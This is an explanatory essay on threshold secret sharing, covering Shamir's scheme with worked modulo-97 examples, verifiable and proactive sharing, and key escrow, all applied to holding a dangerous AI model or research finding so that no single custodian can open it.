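# Threshold secret sharing for dangerous models and findings: custody in which no single holder can act alone

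## Why a result is placed in shared custody

Threshold secret sharing divides a piece of information among several holders so that a set number of them can recover it together, while any smaller number learn nothing about it. Engineers use it mostly to guard cryptographic keys. It also appeals to anyone with a research result too dangerous to publish and too valuable to destroy, such as a trained AI model with harmful abilities or a method for making a pathogen spread more easily, because nobody has to trust a single person with the result.

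Introductions to the subject usually start with a puzzle that Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, took from a 1968 combinatorics textbook by C. L. Liu. Eleven scientists on a secret project want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens if and only if six or more of them are present. If they use ordinary locks, all of which must be unlocked to open the cabinet, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

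Kenyon College's *Solution to Problem 2* derives both numbers by counting groups of five. Any five scientists must lack the key to at least one lock, because otherwise five people would be enough. Two different groups of five cannot lack the key to the same lock, because together they contain at least six people, and any six must be able to open every lock. Each group of five therefore needs its own lock, which requires 462 locks, the number of ways to choose five people from eleven. Each scientist must have the key to the lock that stops any five of the other ten, because joining those five makes a group of six. Each scientist therefore needs 252 keys, the number of ways to choose five people from ten.

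This shows only that smaller numbers would not work. These numbers are enough if each group of five has its own lock, with keys given to the six scientists outside that group. Any five scientists then lack the key to their group's lock. Any six hold every key between them, because only five people lack any given key. The scientists carry 2,772 keys in all.

A smaller case is easier to check by eye. In NCTM's *January Problem to Ponder*, a puzzle from the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, four villagers want a chest that any three of them can open. They need six locks and three keys each:

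| Villager | Lock 1 | Lock 2 | Lock 3 | Lock 4 | Lock 5 | Lock 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no key | no key | no key | key | key | key |
| B | no key | key | key | no key | no key | key |
| C | key | no key | key | no key | key | no key |
| D | key | key | no key | key | no key | no key |

Each lock shuts out exactly one pair of holders. A and B cannot open lock 1, A and C cannot open lock 2, and so on through the six possible pairs.

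Four villagers could live with this. Twenty-one scientists who wanted a majority of eleven would need 352,716 locks. Part of the trouble lies in the cabinet door, as Dreier, Dumas and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Threshold Padlock Systems*, showed with a different piece of carpentry. They held a sliding bar in place with a row of blocks, each under its own padlock, so that the bar comes free once enough blocks are off. Liu's scientists would then need eleven padlocks and one key each, and no padlock system can do the job with fewer. (Dreier and colleagues describe the older assumption as one in which opening any single lock opens the cabinet. The count of 462 in fact needs the opposite, that every lock be open.)

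Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did without the cabinet by treating the secret as data, such as the combination of a safe. He used school algebra to give each scientist one number no longer than the secret. George Blakley, a mathematician at Texas A&M University, independently found a different scheme, which he presented in June 1979, five months before Shamir's paper appeared. The two men usually share the credit for threshold schemes. In *How to Keep a Secret Alive*, Chaum (1985) adds that his own "partial key" technique appeared in a technical report in February 1979, and that Shamir sent him comments on it with a draft of the threshold scheme. Chaum treats this as a case of several people having a good idea at about the same time, which seems fair.

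### One holder, or a copy for everyone

If one person holds the secret, however careful they are, someone can obtain it by robbing or threatening that person alone. The holder could decide, out of conviction or for money, to publish or sell it without anyone else's consent. The holder may also lose the secret. Shamir lists a computer breakdown, a sudden death and sabotage among the misfortunes that would make a single copy inaccessible.

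Coercion deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it works on honest people. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, begins with the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport. An employee had told the robbers which two guards had the keys and combinations to the vault. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over these two, the only guards who could open it, until they gave in, and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, robbers held one bank official's family, kidnapped the wife of another, and made the two men empty the Northern Bank's vault the next day. Two holders were too few in both cases, so the robberies are weak evidence for dividing control in itself. They do suggest that a single holder would have offered little protection, and that it matters whether an attacker can learn who the holders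 are and reach all of them in one night.

The opposite policy is to give everyone a full copy. This nearly eliminates the danger of loss but makes the other dangers worse. Any one of eleven holders can release the secret alone, and a thief can target the most careless. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Shamir names computer break-ins, betrayal and human error as the risks that grow with each copy. A leak is also harder to reverse than a theft of gold, because police can sometimes recover the gold, but nobody can recall a file from everyone who has copied it.

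### Dealer, custodians and shares

Encryption turns a readable file into one that looks like random noise, and a key, a short string of digits, turns it back. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The smallest change to the file gives a quite different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash unless the file is short enough to guess.

Encryption alone does not settle who should have access, because somebody must guard the key. Encrypting the key creates a second key to guard, and Shamir remarks that further encryption changes the problem without solving it. Dividing the key among several holders is one way to avoid this endless series of keys.

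A laboratory might train a model that its staff think is too dangerous to release but want to keep for study. The staff encrypt the model. The laboratory then acts as the *dealer*, the party that starts with the secret. It divides the key into five *shares* and gives one to each of five *custodians*, perhaps a university, a government institute, an auditor, a research body abroad and its own head of security. It sets the *threshold* at three, which makes this a 3-of-5 scheme. One or two shares reveal nothing about the key. If three custodians later bring their shares to one computer, it can work out the key, a step called *reconstruction*. The laboratory can also give each custodian a hash of the encrypted file, so that they can check years later that the file has not changed.

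Splitting the key protects nothing if the dealer keeps a copy of it or of the unencrypted model. Once three shares are combined, the whole key exists in one place again, regardless of what the three custodians agreed to.

Between those two moments, the arrangement can withstand the loss of some shares and the theft of others. Shamir suggests making the number of shares one less than twice the threshold, as with the eleven scientists and their threshold of six. Suppose each scientist now has one share in place of 252 keys. If a fire destroys five shares and a spy reads five of the remaining six, the scientists can still recover the secret, while the spy learns nothing about it. If the scientists held full copies instead, the spy would learn the secret by reading just one.

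### A key, a file and a finding

The laboratory in this example divided a key and left the model in one piece, which is the normal practice for anything large. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, and each share in Shamir's scheme is about the same size as the secret, so a custodian can keep a share on a sheet of paper. The *weights* of a model, the numbers that make it up and that anyone needs in order to run it, take up far more space. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, and eleven shares of that file would fill twenty-two. Dividing only the key avoids this storage, but custody then also depends on the strength of the encryption and on the absence of a readable copy, for instance on a backup disk or on the machines that trained the model. The model also can't be used while it is encrypted, so anyone who wants to study it has to create a readable copy somewhere.

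A finding is hard to lock up because people carry it in their heads. The eleven scientists in Liu's problem presumably wrote the documents in the cabinet, so any one of them could recite much of the contents. Custody can withhold from them only what nobody remembers, such as a long genetic sequence, a table of measurements or the exact settings of a machine. If the whole finding is that a simple method works, locking away the paper gives little protection, at least against people who have read it.

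A sentence that switches off a model's safeguards may be as short as a random 32-byte key, but a person who has read the sentence once may well remember it, whereas almost nobody memorises such a key by accident. Length alone therefore does not separate the two cases. For any result, it is more useful to ask who already knows it and whether they could reproduce it without the file.

### Guards, signatures and shares

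People use "needing two keys" to describe arrangements that work in different ways, and the differences matter a good deal when the result in custody is dangerous.

Under a two-person rule, the protected thing stays whole, and guards, locks or software keep anyone from reaching it alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step. It defines a similar term, *dual authorization*, as a system of storage that requires the presence and actions of two such people. Pedersen reports that the US Air Force sets up "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons and requires everyone working in them to know the task well enough to notice when a colleague does something wrong. The rule's great strength is that people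 watch each other work, which custodians who keep their shares at home do not do.

The weakness is that the protection depends entirely on the barrier. Pedersen describes how, in 1855, the South-Eastern Railway carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the keys in different towns so that nobody on the train could open the safes. A thief got a wax impression of one key from a contact inside the company and made his own impression of the other, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. Software barriers can fail in a similar way. A server that releases a file only after two approvals still has the whole file on its disk, so an administrator who can read the disk needs no approval.

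Under a multi-signature rule, each person has their own complete key, and a checking system accepts a message only if it carries enough valid signatures. A digital signature is a number computed from a message with a private key, and anyone else can check it. Andresen (2011), in *M-of-N Standard Transactions*, proposed such a rule for the cryptocurrency Bitcoin. In one of his examples, a payment needs signatures from both the owner's computer and a protection service, so a hacker who controls the computer cannot spend the money alone. The rule works without dividing or reassembling a secret. Each signer also approves one particular transaction, which Garzik (2014) stressed as an advantage over dividing a key in *Presenting a BIP for Shamir's Secret Sharing of Bitcoin private keys*, a thread on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list.

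But signatures authorise an action without hiding anything. The rule works for Bitcoin because the computers on the network reject a payment that lacks the right signatures. A file of weights involves no such check, so anyone with a readable copy can run the model without a signature.

Secret sharing keeps information hidden without a guard. According to NIST's *split knowledge* entry, a group one share short of the threshold has no information about the key, except possibly its length. Just cutting a secret into pieces falls well short of this standard. Pedersen cites a 1973 Sandia report on the locks of nuclear weapons, in which two men each set half of the code. On a five-digit version, both men could see the middle digit, so each had only two digits left to guess. If every digit runs from 0 to 9, that leaves a hundred combinations, compared with a hundred thousand for a stranger or for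 someone holding one proper share.

A divided key is vulnerable when it is reconstructed. Shamir's example is a company that requires three executives to approve every cheque. Each executive carries a magnetic card with a share on it, and a machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the company's signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices. However, the rebuilt key could sign any cheque, so the executives have to trust the machine to sign only the one they approved. Hearn (2014), in the same thread as Garzik, objected to dividing a key because somebody eventually has to reassemble it. Under a multi-signature rule, the three executives would each sign only that cheque.

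Dreier and colleagues point out that a cabinet with padlocks has another advantage, which is that its owners can lock it again. Once six scientists have rebuilt the combination of a safe, they all know it and must change it. The custodians of an encrypted model can also choose a new key, but this doesn't secure any copy that somebody made while the file was open. A finding can't be secured again this way, because everyone who read it still knows it.

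## How a secret is divided

If a dealer cuts an ordinary text document into five parts and gives one to each of five custodians, each custodian can read a fifth of it. The part that lists the materials for a laboratory method may be most of what a thief wants.

Cutting a random key into pieces has the same flaw as the divided codes on the nuclear weapon locks, because each known piece leaves less of the key to guess. If the dealer cuts a 32-byte key into four pieces of eight bytes, three custodians who pool theirs reduce the search from 2²⁵⁶ values, far too many for any computer, to 2⁶⁴. An attacker with enough rented hardware could search that many. Cutting also doesn't protect against loss, because the owners need every piece.

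### Adding random numbers

A better method mixes the secret with random numbers, using arithmetic on remainders. Working modulo 97 means keeping only the remainder after division by 97, so 100 counts as 3 and −47 counts as 50.

If the secret is 42 and there are three custodians, the dealer picks two random numbers from 0 to 96, say 71 and 18, and gives them to the first two custodians. The third custodian gets 42 − 71 − 18, which is −47, or 50 after adding 97. The three shares add up to 139, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

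The first two custodians hold only random numbers, which the dealer picked without regard to the secret. The first and third also learn nothing about the secret. Their shares add up to 121, or 24 modulo 97, so they know the secret is 24 plus the missing share, modulo 97. But the missing share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, and therefore so is the secret.

This is an n-of-n scheme, in which all the custodians must take part. It works for any number of custodians, but if one of them loses a share, the secret cannot be recovered. The dealer can set a lower threshold by running the scheme separately for every group of that size. A 3-of-5 scheme has ten such groups, and each custodian belongs to six of them and so holds six shares. Liu's eleven scientists would need 462 runs, one for each group of six, and each scientist would hold 252 shares, the same as the numbers of padlocks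 and keys.

### Shamir's polynomial

Shamir reduced this to one share per custodian by using curves. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. In general, k points determine a curve whose formula contains powers of x up to k − 1. For a threshold of three, the dealer needs a formula with x and x² terms.

To divide the secret 42 among five custodians, the dealer picks two random numbers, say 15 and 7, and writes

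f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x² (modulo 97).

The secret is the value of the formula at x = 0. Custodian 1 gets the value at x = 1, custodian 2 the value at x = 2, and so on:

| Custodian | Value of the formula | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 53 |
| 4 | 214 | 20 |
| 5 | 292 | 1 |

The dealer should then destroy the formula. The list of which custodian has which number from 1 to 5 can be public, since only the shares need to stay private.

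The first three custodians recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. That gives 3·64 − 3·3 + 53 = 236, which is 42 modulo 97. The rule works for any formula of the form s + ax + bx² because the x terms (3a − 6a + 3a) and the x² terms (3b − 12b + 9b) both sum to zero, leaving only s.

Other groups of three use other multipliers. The multiplier for custodian i is the product of j/(j − i) for each of the other two custodians j. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 get 10, −15 and 6, and 10·53 − 15·20 + 6·1 happens to be 236 again. Custodians 1, 4 and 5 get 5/3, −5/3 and 1. Because 97 is prime, every number from 1 to 96 has a partner that multiplies with it to give 1 modulo 97. The partner of 3 is 65, since 3·65 = 195, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 65. The multipliers become 34, −34 and 1, and 34·64 − 34·20 + 1 = 1,497,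 which again leaves 42. Modulo 96, the number 3 has no such partner, so these three custodians could not compute their multipliers.

A real key is much larger than 42. The dealer can either use a prime of about 78 digits, large enough for a 32-byte key, or break the key into blocks and divide each block separately. Shamir recommends blocks for long secrets and notes that 16-bit numbers are enough for schemes with up to 64,000 shares. Each block has its own random formula, and each custodian gets a share of every block but cannot read any block alone, as they could if the key were simply cut into pieces.

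### Why two shares reveal nothing

Custodians 1 and 2 know their own shares, 64 and 3, and the rule for recovering the secret. If the third share is y, the secret is 3·64 − 3·3 + y = 86 + y modulo 97. If y is 11, the secret is 0. If y is 12, the secret is 1, and so on, wrapping around to y = 10, which makes the secret 96. Each of the 97 possible secrets corresponds to exactly one value of the third share.

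That alone would not be enough, because some values of y might be more likely than others. The dealer's random choices rule this out. For every possible secret, exactly one pair of random numbers would have given the first two custodians 64 and 3. The pair is 78 and 83 for a secret of 0, and 62 and 56 for a secret of 43. The dealer was equally likely to pick any of the 9,409 possible pairs, so knowing the two shares gives no reason to prefer one secret to another. Shamir's proof uses the same argument for any prime and any threshold, when an attacker holds one share fewer than the threshold.

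A more powerful computer doesn't help the two custodians, because no calculation on their shares can narrow down the secret. This is what *perfect* secrecy means. It guarantees only that the shares add no information, so if custodian 1 already suspected that the secret was 42, seeing both shares makes that suspicion neither stronger nor weaker.

The remainders are essential to the proof. In ordinary arithmetic, the first two shares would be 64 and 100. If the formula is written as s + ax + bx², the two custodians would know that s + a + b = 64 and s + 2a + 4b = 100. These equations give s = 28 + 2b, so the secret must be even. If the custodians also knew that the dealer never used negative numbers, only thirteen possibilities would remain, the even numbers from 28 to 52.

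The proof also assumes that the dealer's numbers are random. A custodian who could guess the 15 and the 7 could compute the secret alone, since 64 − 15 − 7 is 42. *Sharing Secrets Among Friends*, an entry on the blog Schneier on Security, warns chiefly that the scheme is only as good as its random number generator. Custodians can't tell from their shares whether the dealer's numbers were random, because a share made with badly chosen numbers looks like any other.

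### Long secrets and short shares

In a perfect scheme, where groups below the threshold learn nothing about the secret, every share must be at least as long as the secret. Once the first two shares are fixed, the third must still be able to lead to any of the 97 secrets, and each secret requires a different third share, so the third share must have at least 97 possible values. The same argument applies to schemes that don't use curves. *Secret Sharing Schemes* (Csirmaz, 2008) lists the result as folklore, meaning that it is widely known but no one is sure who proved it first. Shamir's shares have exactly this minimum length, so no perfect scheme can have shorter ones.

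Five perfect shares of a two-terabyte model would take up ten terabytes. Encrypting the model and dividing only the key avoids this, but somebody still has to store the encrypted file. In *Secret Sharing Made Short*, a 1993 cryptography conference paper, Hugo Krawczyk proposes that the dealer distribute the file among the custodians in fragments, any three of which are enough to rebuild it.

To make the fragments, the dealer takes the encrypted file three numbers at a time and uses all three in a formula for the same sort of curve. The numbers 8, 30 and 61 become 8 + 30x + 61x², and each custodian stores the value at their own x. Three custodians can together work out the formula and so recover all three numbers. In Shamir's scheme, the formula contains one number of the secret and two random ones. Here all three come from the file, so each fragment is a third as long as the file. The fragments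 reveal something about the encrypted file, but this does no harm as long as the encryption holds.

Krawczyk's example is a confidential database stored across five servers, any three of which can together recover it. His method takes 66% more storage than a single copy, while perfect shares take 400% more. For the two-terabyte model, each custodian would store about two-thirds of a terabyte and a 32-byte share of the key.

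Two dishonest custodians gain nothing by combining what they have, unless they can break the encryption. Their two shares of the key are random numbers that a stranger could have made up, so the stranger could learn as much about the model by studying the encrypted file alone. Krawczyk also points out that supposedly perfect schemes usually depend on encryption anyway, for instance when the dealer sends the shares over a network.

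He was less happy with another way of shortening shares, the *ramp scheme*, in which information about the secret leaks gradually as custodians below the threshold combine their shares. The amount that leaks is easy to calculate, but it is harder to work out how much the leak matters. An attacker might rule out a particular value of the secret long before reaching the threshold.

Splitting the encrypted file into fragments is only one way to store it, and not always the best. The laboratory could keep the only copy of the two-terabyte model. This takes little storage, but the laboratory could then destroy the model or refuse to hand it over, whatever the custodians decided. Each custodian could keep a full copy, so that the file survives as long as one copy does, but this takes ten terabytes, the same as perfect shares. A separate archive could store the file and hold no share of the key,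 so that custodians who met in secret would have a key but no file to decrypt. The archive would in effect have a veto. Fragments give nobody a veto, but they need as much care as the key shares, because losing three of the five fragments destroys the model even if all the key shares survive.

Anyone who copies the encrypted file today can keep it until somebody finds a weakness in the encryption, and then open it without any shares. Encryption that may last twenty years is a poor choice for a secret that must stay safe for fifty. This is a reason to use perfect shares wherever the secret is small enough. A written finding of ten pages might fill 50 kilobytes, and the dealer can divide the text itself into five shares of 50 kilobytes each, which leaves no encrypted file to copy.

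### Rules other than a plain threshold

A threshold scheme treats all custodians alike, which may not suit the people involved. Two rival governments, for example, might each appoint three custodians and require at least two from each side to recover the secret. A plain 4-of-6 scheme doesn't guarantee this, because three custodians from one side would need only one from the other.

The list of groups that can recover a secret is its *access structure*. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on such problems at Sandia National Laboratories, also calls it a concurrence scheme in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*. A threshold is the simplest kind, and the dealer can build the rule for the two governments from parts already described.

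The dealer first splits 42 into two numbers that are both needed, say 60 and 79, which add up to 139, or 42 modulo 97. The dealer then divides each number with a 2-of-3 scheme, using a straight line. Custodians on the first side get values of 60 + 11x, which are 71, 82 and 93. Those on the second side get values of 79 + 25x, which are 7, 32 and 57 modulo 97. Two custodians from each side can recover both numbers and add them. Three from the first side and one from the second can recover the 60, but a single point on the second line fits every possible value of the other number, so they learn nothing about the secret. Nine of the fifteen possible groups of four can recover the secret.

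Shamir also suggested giving important people more than one share. In his example of a company with a threshold of three, the president has three shares, each vice-president has two and each executive has one. The president can sign a cheque alone, while a vice-president needs one other person.

No distribution of extra shares could produce the rule for the two governments, though. Call the custodians A1, A2 and A3 on one side and B1, B2 and B3 on the other. The groups {A1, A2, A3, B1} and {A1, B1, B2, B3} must both fall short of the threshold, while {A1, A2, B1, B2} and {A1, A3, B1, B3} must both reach it. But each custodian appears as many times in the first two groups as in the last two, so both pairs of groups have the same total number of shares. The first two groups therefore cannot both fall short while the last two both reach the threshold.

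A dealer can enforce any access structure in which adding people to a group never takes away its ability to open the secret. Beimel (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Secret-Sharing Schemes for k-Hypergraphs*, explains that the length of the shares in the best general schemes so far can grow exponentially with the number of custodians, but nobody has proved that they need to be nearly that long. This has little practical importance with six or ten custodians and a 32-byte key. A complicated rule is more likely to fail because its users misunderstand it than because its shares are too long.

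### How custodians check their shares

So far the custodians have had to trust the dealer. Suppose the dealer, by mistake or on purpose, sends custodian 3 the number 54 instead of the correct share, 53. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 would then recover 43, while custodians 1, 2 and 4 would recover 42. The custodians wouldn't notice until they needed the secret, and they might then not know which group had the right answer or who was at fault.

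If the dealer digitally signed every share, a custodian could not later hand in a false number and claim that it came from the dealer. Signatures would not help against a dishonest dealer, who could sign a wrong share. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, found a way for each custodian to check their own share without seeing anyone else's. Earlier methods required the dealer and the custodians to exchange questions and answers. In Feldman's, only the dealer sends messages, so it would work even for a secret divided among an entire nation.

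The method relies on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Raising a number g to a known power modulo a large prime p is quick. Working out the power from the result is the *discrete logarithm* problem, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to solve it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. A large quantum computer could solve it. The dealer publishes g raised to each number in the formula:

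A₀ = g^42, A₁ = g^15, A₂ = g^7 (modulo p).

Custodian i then checks that

g^(share i) = A₀ · A₁^i · A₂^(i²) (modulo p).

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to 42 + 15i + 7i². That exponent is the correct share for custodian i, and the check succeeds only if the dealer sent it.

Small numbers show the check at work. Let p be 389 and g be 16. This pair suits the example because 16 raised to the power 97 leaves 1 modulo 389, so the exponents follow arithmetic modulo 97. The dealer publishes 25, 278 and 171. Custodian 2, whose share is 3, works out 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 206 modulo 389. The right-hand side is 25 · 278² · 171⁴, which also leaves 206. If the dealer had sent 4, the left-hand side would have been 184, and custodian 2 would have known at once that something was wrong. (With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret by trying all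 97 powers of 16 until one of them gives 25.)

Anyone can also use the published values to check shares at reconstruction. They can compute the right-hand side for custodian 3, so if that custodian hands in 54, they can detect the false share before it spoils the result.

A correct set of shares proves only that the shares are consistent with one another. The dealer could correctly divide the number 42 when the key to the encrypted model is 17, or could encrypt a worthless file and divide the correct key to it. Custodians would need other evidence of what is in the file.

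Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) note in *Proactive Secret Sharing* that a published value such as g^42 reveals partial information about the secret. This may not matter much for a random 32-byte key, but it matters a great deal for a secret that someone might guess, such as a short sentence, because a thief can raise g to each guess and compare the result with the published value. Torben Pedersen (a cryptographer at Aarhus University, not the historian of two-person control) solved this problem in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*. In his scheme, the dealer masks every published value with a second set of random numbers, so the values reveal nothing about the secret even to someone with unlimited computing power. Each custodian therefore has to keep two numbers instead of one.

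### Refreshing the shares

Custody of a dangerous model may last for decades, which gives a patient thief time to steal one share this year and another in five years' time. Shamir's answer was to change the shares from time to time and leave the secret alone. The dealer needs a second random formula whose value at x = 0 is zero, such as

g(x) = 5x + 11x² (modulo 97),

where g is now the name of a formula and has nothing to do with the 16 in Feldman's check. Each custodian adds the value at their own x to their old share:

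| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 2 | 3 | 54 | 57 |
| 3 | 53 | 17 | 70 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The new shares fit the formula 42 + 20x + 18x², which still equals 42 at x = 0. The first three new shares give 3·80 − 3·57 + 70 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. A thief with the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 and the new share of custodian 3 gets 3·64 − 3·3 + 70 = 253, which is 59 modulo 97 instead of 42. The thief can't correct the error because the amount added to the third share was random.

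Herzberg and colleagues showed how custodians can refresh their shares on a schedule without a dealer. Each custodian picks a random formula that equals zero at x = 0 and sends every other custodian the value meant for them. Everyone adds the values they receive to their old share, then erases the old share. In their example of a secret that must last five years, refreshing the shares every week gives a thief one week, instead of five years, to reach the threshold.

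A dishonest custodian could corrupt the secret during a refresh by using a formula whose value at x = 0 is, say, 5, which would turn 42 into 47. The custodians therefore run Feldman's check on each other's formulas, leaving out A₀ because the constant has to be zero. If one custodian accuses another of sending a bad value, the accused reveals that value and everyone checks it. The protocol assumes that fewer than half of the custodians are dishonest or under an attacker's control in any one period. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (Chen and Lindell, 2024) gives a version of Feldman's scheme that remains secure when most participants are dishonest, with its own procedures for refreshing shares and adding participants. A dishonest participant can presumably still halt such a procedure by refusing to take part.

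Refreshing helps only if custodians erase their old shares, including any backups. Nobody else can confirm that they have, and better mathematics can't remove this weakness. Old shares don't work with new ones, but they still work with each other. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 keep their old shares of 64, 3 and 53, those three numbers will always give the secret, 42.

### Replacing a share or a custodian

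A custodian who loses a share can recover it without anyone rebuilding the secret. Suppose custodian 5 has lost the new share, 10. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 sent their shares, custodian 5 could work out the missing share, but also the secret. In the method of Herzberg and colleagues, the three custodians first disguise their shares by adding a random formula whose value is zero at x = 5. For example, (x − 5)(2x + 3) takes 20, 21 and 18 off the three shares, turning them into 60, 36 and 52. To find the value at x = 5, custodian 5 uses the multipliers 3, −8 and 6 and gets 3·60 − 8·36 + 6·52 = 204, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 97. At x = 0 the disguised shares give 27, which does not reveal the secret.

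Each of the three helpers contributes a random formula to the disguise, so none of them knows all of it. The same procedure creates a share for a new custodian. If a sixth custodian joins at x = 6, the disguise must be zero at that point. The threshold stays at three.

Removing a custodian is harder. Shamir observed that a share is deleted only when the departing custodian makes it inaccessible even to themselves. The remaining custodians can refresh their shares without including the former custodian, so that the old share no longer works with the new ones. This stops one former custodian acting alone, but three who kept shares from the same refresh period can still reconstruct the secret together, even if they left in different years.

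Sometimes an entire group of custodians has to hand over to another, perhaps because an institution closes or the parties want a different threshold. Wong and Wing (2001) describe a protocol for this in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*. Each of three old custodians acts as a dealer and divides their own share among the new group, using the new threshold. Each new custodian receives one small share from every old custodian and combines the three with the familiar multipliers 3, −3 and 1. The result is a proper share of the original secret, and the secret never exists in one place during the handover.

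Feldman's check lets the new custodians confirm that each old custodian divided their share correctly, but Wong and Wing prove that this is not enough, because an old custodian could correctly divide a false share. The new custodians also have to confirm that the old group divided genuine shares of the original secret, which they can do using the values that the first dealer published.

Blockchain designers are interested in doing this on a much larger scale. *Practical Non-interactive Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing with Thousands of Parties* (Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky, 2021) considers a secret that passes along a sequence of committees, possibly with thousands of members. One proposed use is to disclose hidden data once the network agrees that an event has happened. Anyone can check the shares in such a scheme, even without holding one. The scheme would be excessive for five institutions,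 though a public check might appeal to outsiders who want to know that a handover went properly.

### A key with no dealer

The dealer knew the whole secret at the start and may still know it, however well the custodians protect their shares. Unlike a set of weights or a finding, a key only has to be random, so the custodians can generate one without a dealer.

Two people can divide the combination of a suitable vault between them. Each enters a random four-digit number that the other doesn't see, and the lock adds the two numbers digit by digit, ignoring carries, to set the combination. If one enters 3815 and the other 9247, the combination is 2052. Neither person knows the combination, and either would have one chance in ten thousand of guessing it.

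Torben Pedersen showed how a group can choose a secret together and divide it among themselves with a threshold. In a 3-of-5 scheme, each of five custodians picks a random number, splits it into five shares, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. If the numbers are 12, 88, 30, 55 and 51, they add up to 236, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97, so the key is 42. Nobody does this sum, but each custodian adds up the five shares they hold, and the total is their share of 42, because adding five formulas gives another formula of the same kind. The custodian who picked 12 knows only that 12 went into the total. Two custodians who pool everything they have still can't work out the other three numbers.

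A custodian who sees what the others have published before choosing a number may be able to influence the result. Versions of the protocol that guard against this require every custodian to commit to a choice first. The custodians also run Feldman's or Pedersen's check on one another, since each of the five is now a dealer who might cheat.

Multiplying the five values of A₀ published for Feldman's check gives g^42, or 25 in the small example. This number can serve as a *public key*, which anyone can use to encrypt something that only the matching private key will open. The private key is 42, which nobody has ever seen. A laboratory could encrypt its model with an ordinary random key, encrypt that key with the custodians' public key, and then erase the unencrypted model and the ordinary key. It would never have had the private key, but the custodians would have to take its word for the erasure.

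## Possession: what each party has

The custodians cannot tell a laboratory that has erased its copy of a key from one that only claims to have done so. Who can open a secret depends on what each party actually has, and a party can "have" a secret to very different degrees.

A party may have a share of the key. They may have the encrypted file, which they can't read but can destroy, or keep until somebody breaks the encryption. They may be able to use a key without seeing it, as a shopper uses the key in a bank card's chip. Or they may know the key, so that they can copy it and use it however they like. Someone's ability to use a key they can't see can be revoked, as when a bank cancels a card, but nobody can make a person forget a key they know or give up a hidden copy.

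In the laboratory's 3-of-5 scheme, the parties stand as follows:

| Party | Shares of the key | Encrypted model | Can use the key | Knows the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | one | only if the dealer supplied a copy | with two other custodians | no |
| Dealer who erased nothing | can recreate all five | yes | yes | yes |
| Dealer who kept only the encrypted model | none | yes | no | no |
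| Thief with two shares | two | only if they copied that too | with one more share | no |

With two stolen shares, the thief knows no more about the key than a stranger does, but needs only one more share to reconstruct it. Any of the other three custodians could supply that share, so the thief can target whichever is easiest to bribe or threaten. A custodian who has not heard of the theft has no reason to take extra care. Refreshing the shares makes the stolen ones useless if the custodians do it before the thief gets a third.

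Schneier (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, passes on a classification by Ittay Eyal that helps with mixed cases. A key is *safe* if only its user has access, *lost* if nobody has, *leaked* if both the user and an adversary have, and *stolen* if only the adversary has. The same words fit each share. The custodians can open the secret if at least three shares are safe or leaked, and the thief can if at least three are leaked or stolen:

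| Safe shares | Leaked | Stolen | Lost | Custodians have | Thief has | State of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | safe |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | leaked |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | stolen |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | lost |

In the last row, a thief takes two shares and a fire destroys another. Nobody can then recover the secret unless the thief and the custodians agree to combine their shares.

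Schneier suggests assigning a probability to each change of state and designing the system around those numbers. This is difficult in long custody because a leaked share looks just like a safe one. For example, somebody could photograph a share written on paper and put it back in its envelope, and the custodian would still have the paper.

### What the dealer keeps

Dividing a key into five shares does not delete the original key. It may still be in the memory of the dealer's computer, in a backup or in a debugging log.

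Custodians can't check from outside whether the dealer has erased every copy of the key and of the readable model. They could confirm that the laboratory still has a working copy of the model by sending it fresh questions and looking at the answers, but they can't confirm in this way that it has no copy, because a laboratory with a hidden one can always respond as though it had none. It is worth having inspectors watch staff wipe the disks they know about, but undisclosed disks could still hold copies.

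The US government faced a version of this problem with the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls strongly but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and two government bodies, called escrow agents, each stored one component of it in a 2-of-2 scheme.

NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required each component to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". *Key Escrowing Today*, by Miles Smid, who managed the programme at NIST, and Dorothy Denning, one of its outside reviewers, describes a different procedure. By their account, each agent brought a random number on a disk to a secure room, where a workstation mixed the two numbers with characters that the agents' officers typed. The workstation used the result to produce a complete key and a random first component for each chip. It then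 combined these to get the second component, using a binary form of the subtraction in the earlier example with 42. Both agents contributed to the randomness, but the workstation had every key in the batch.

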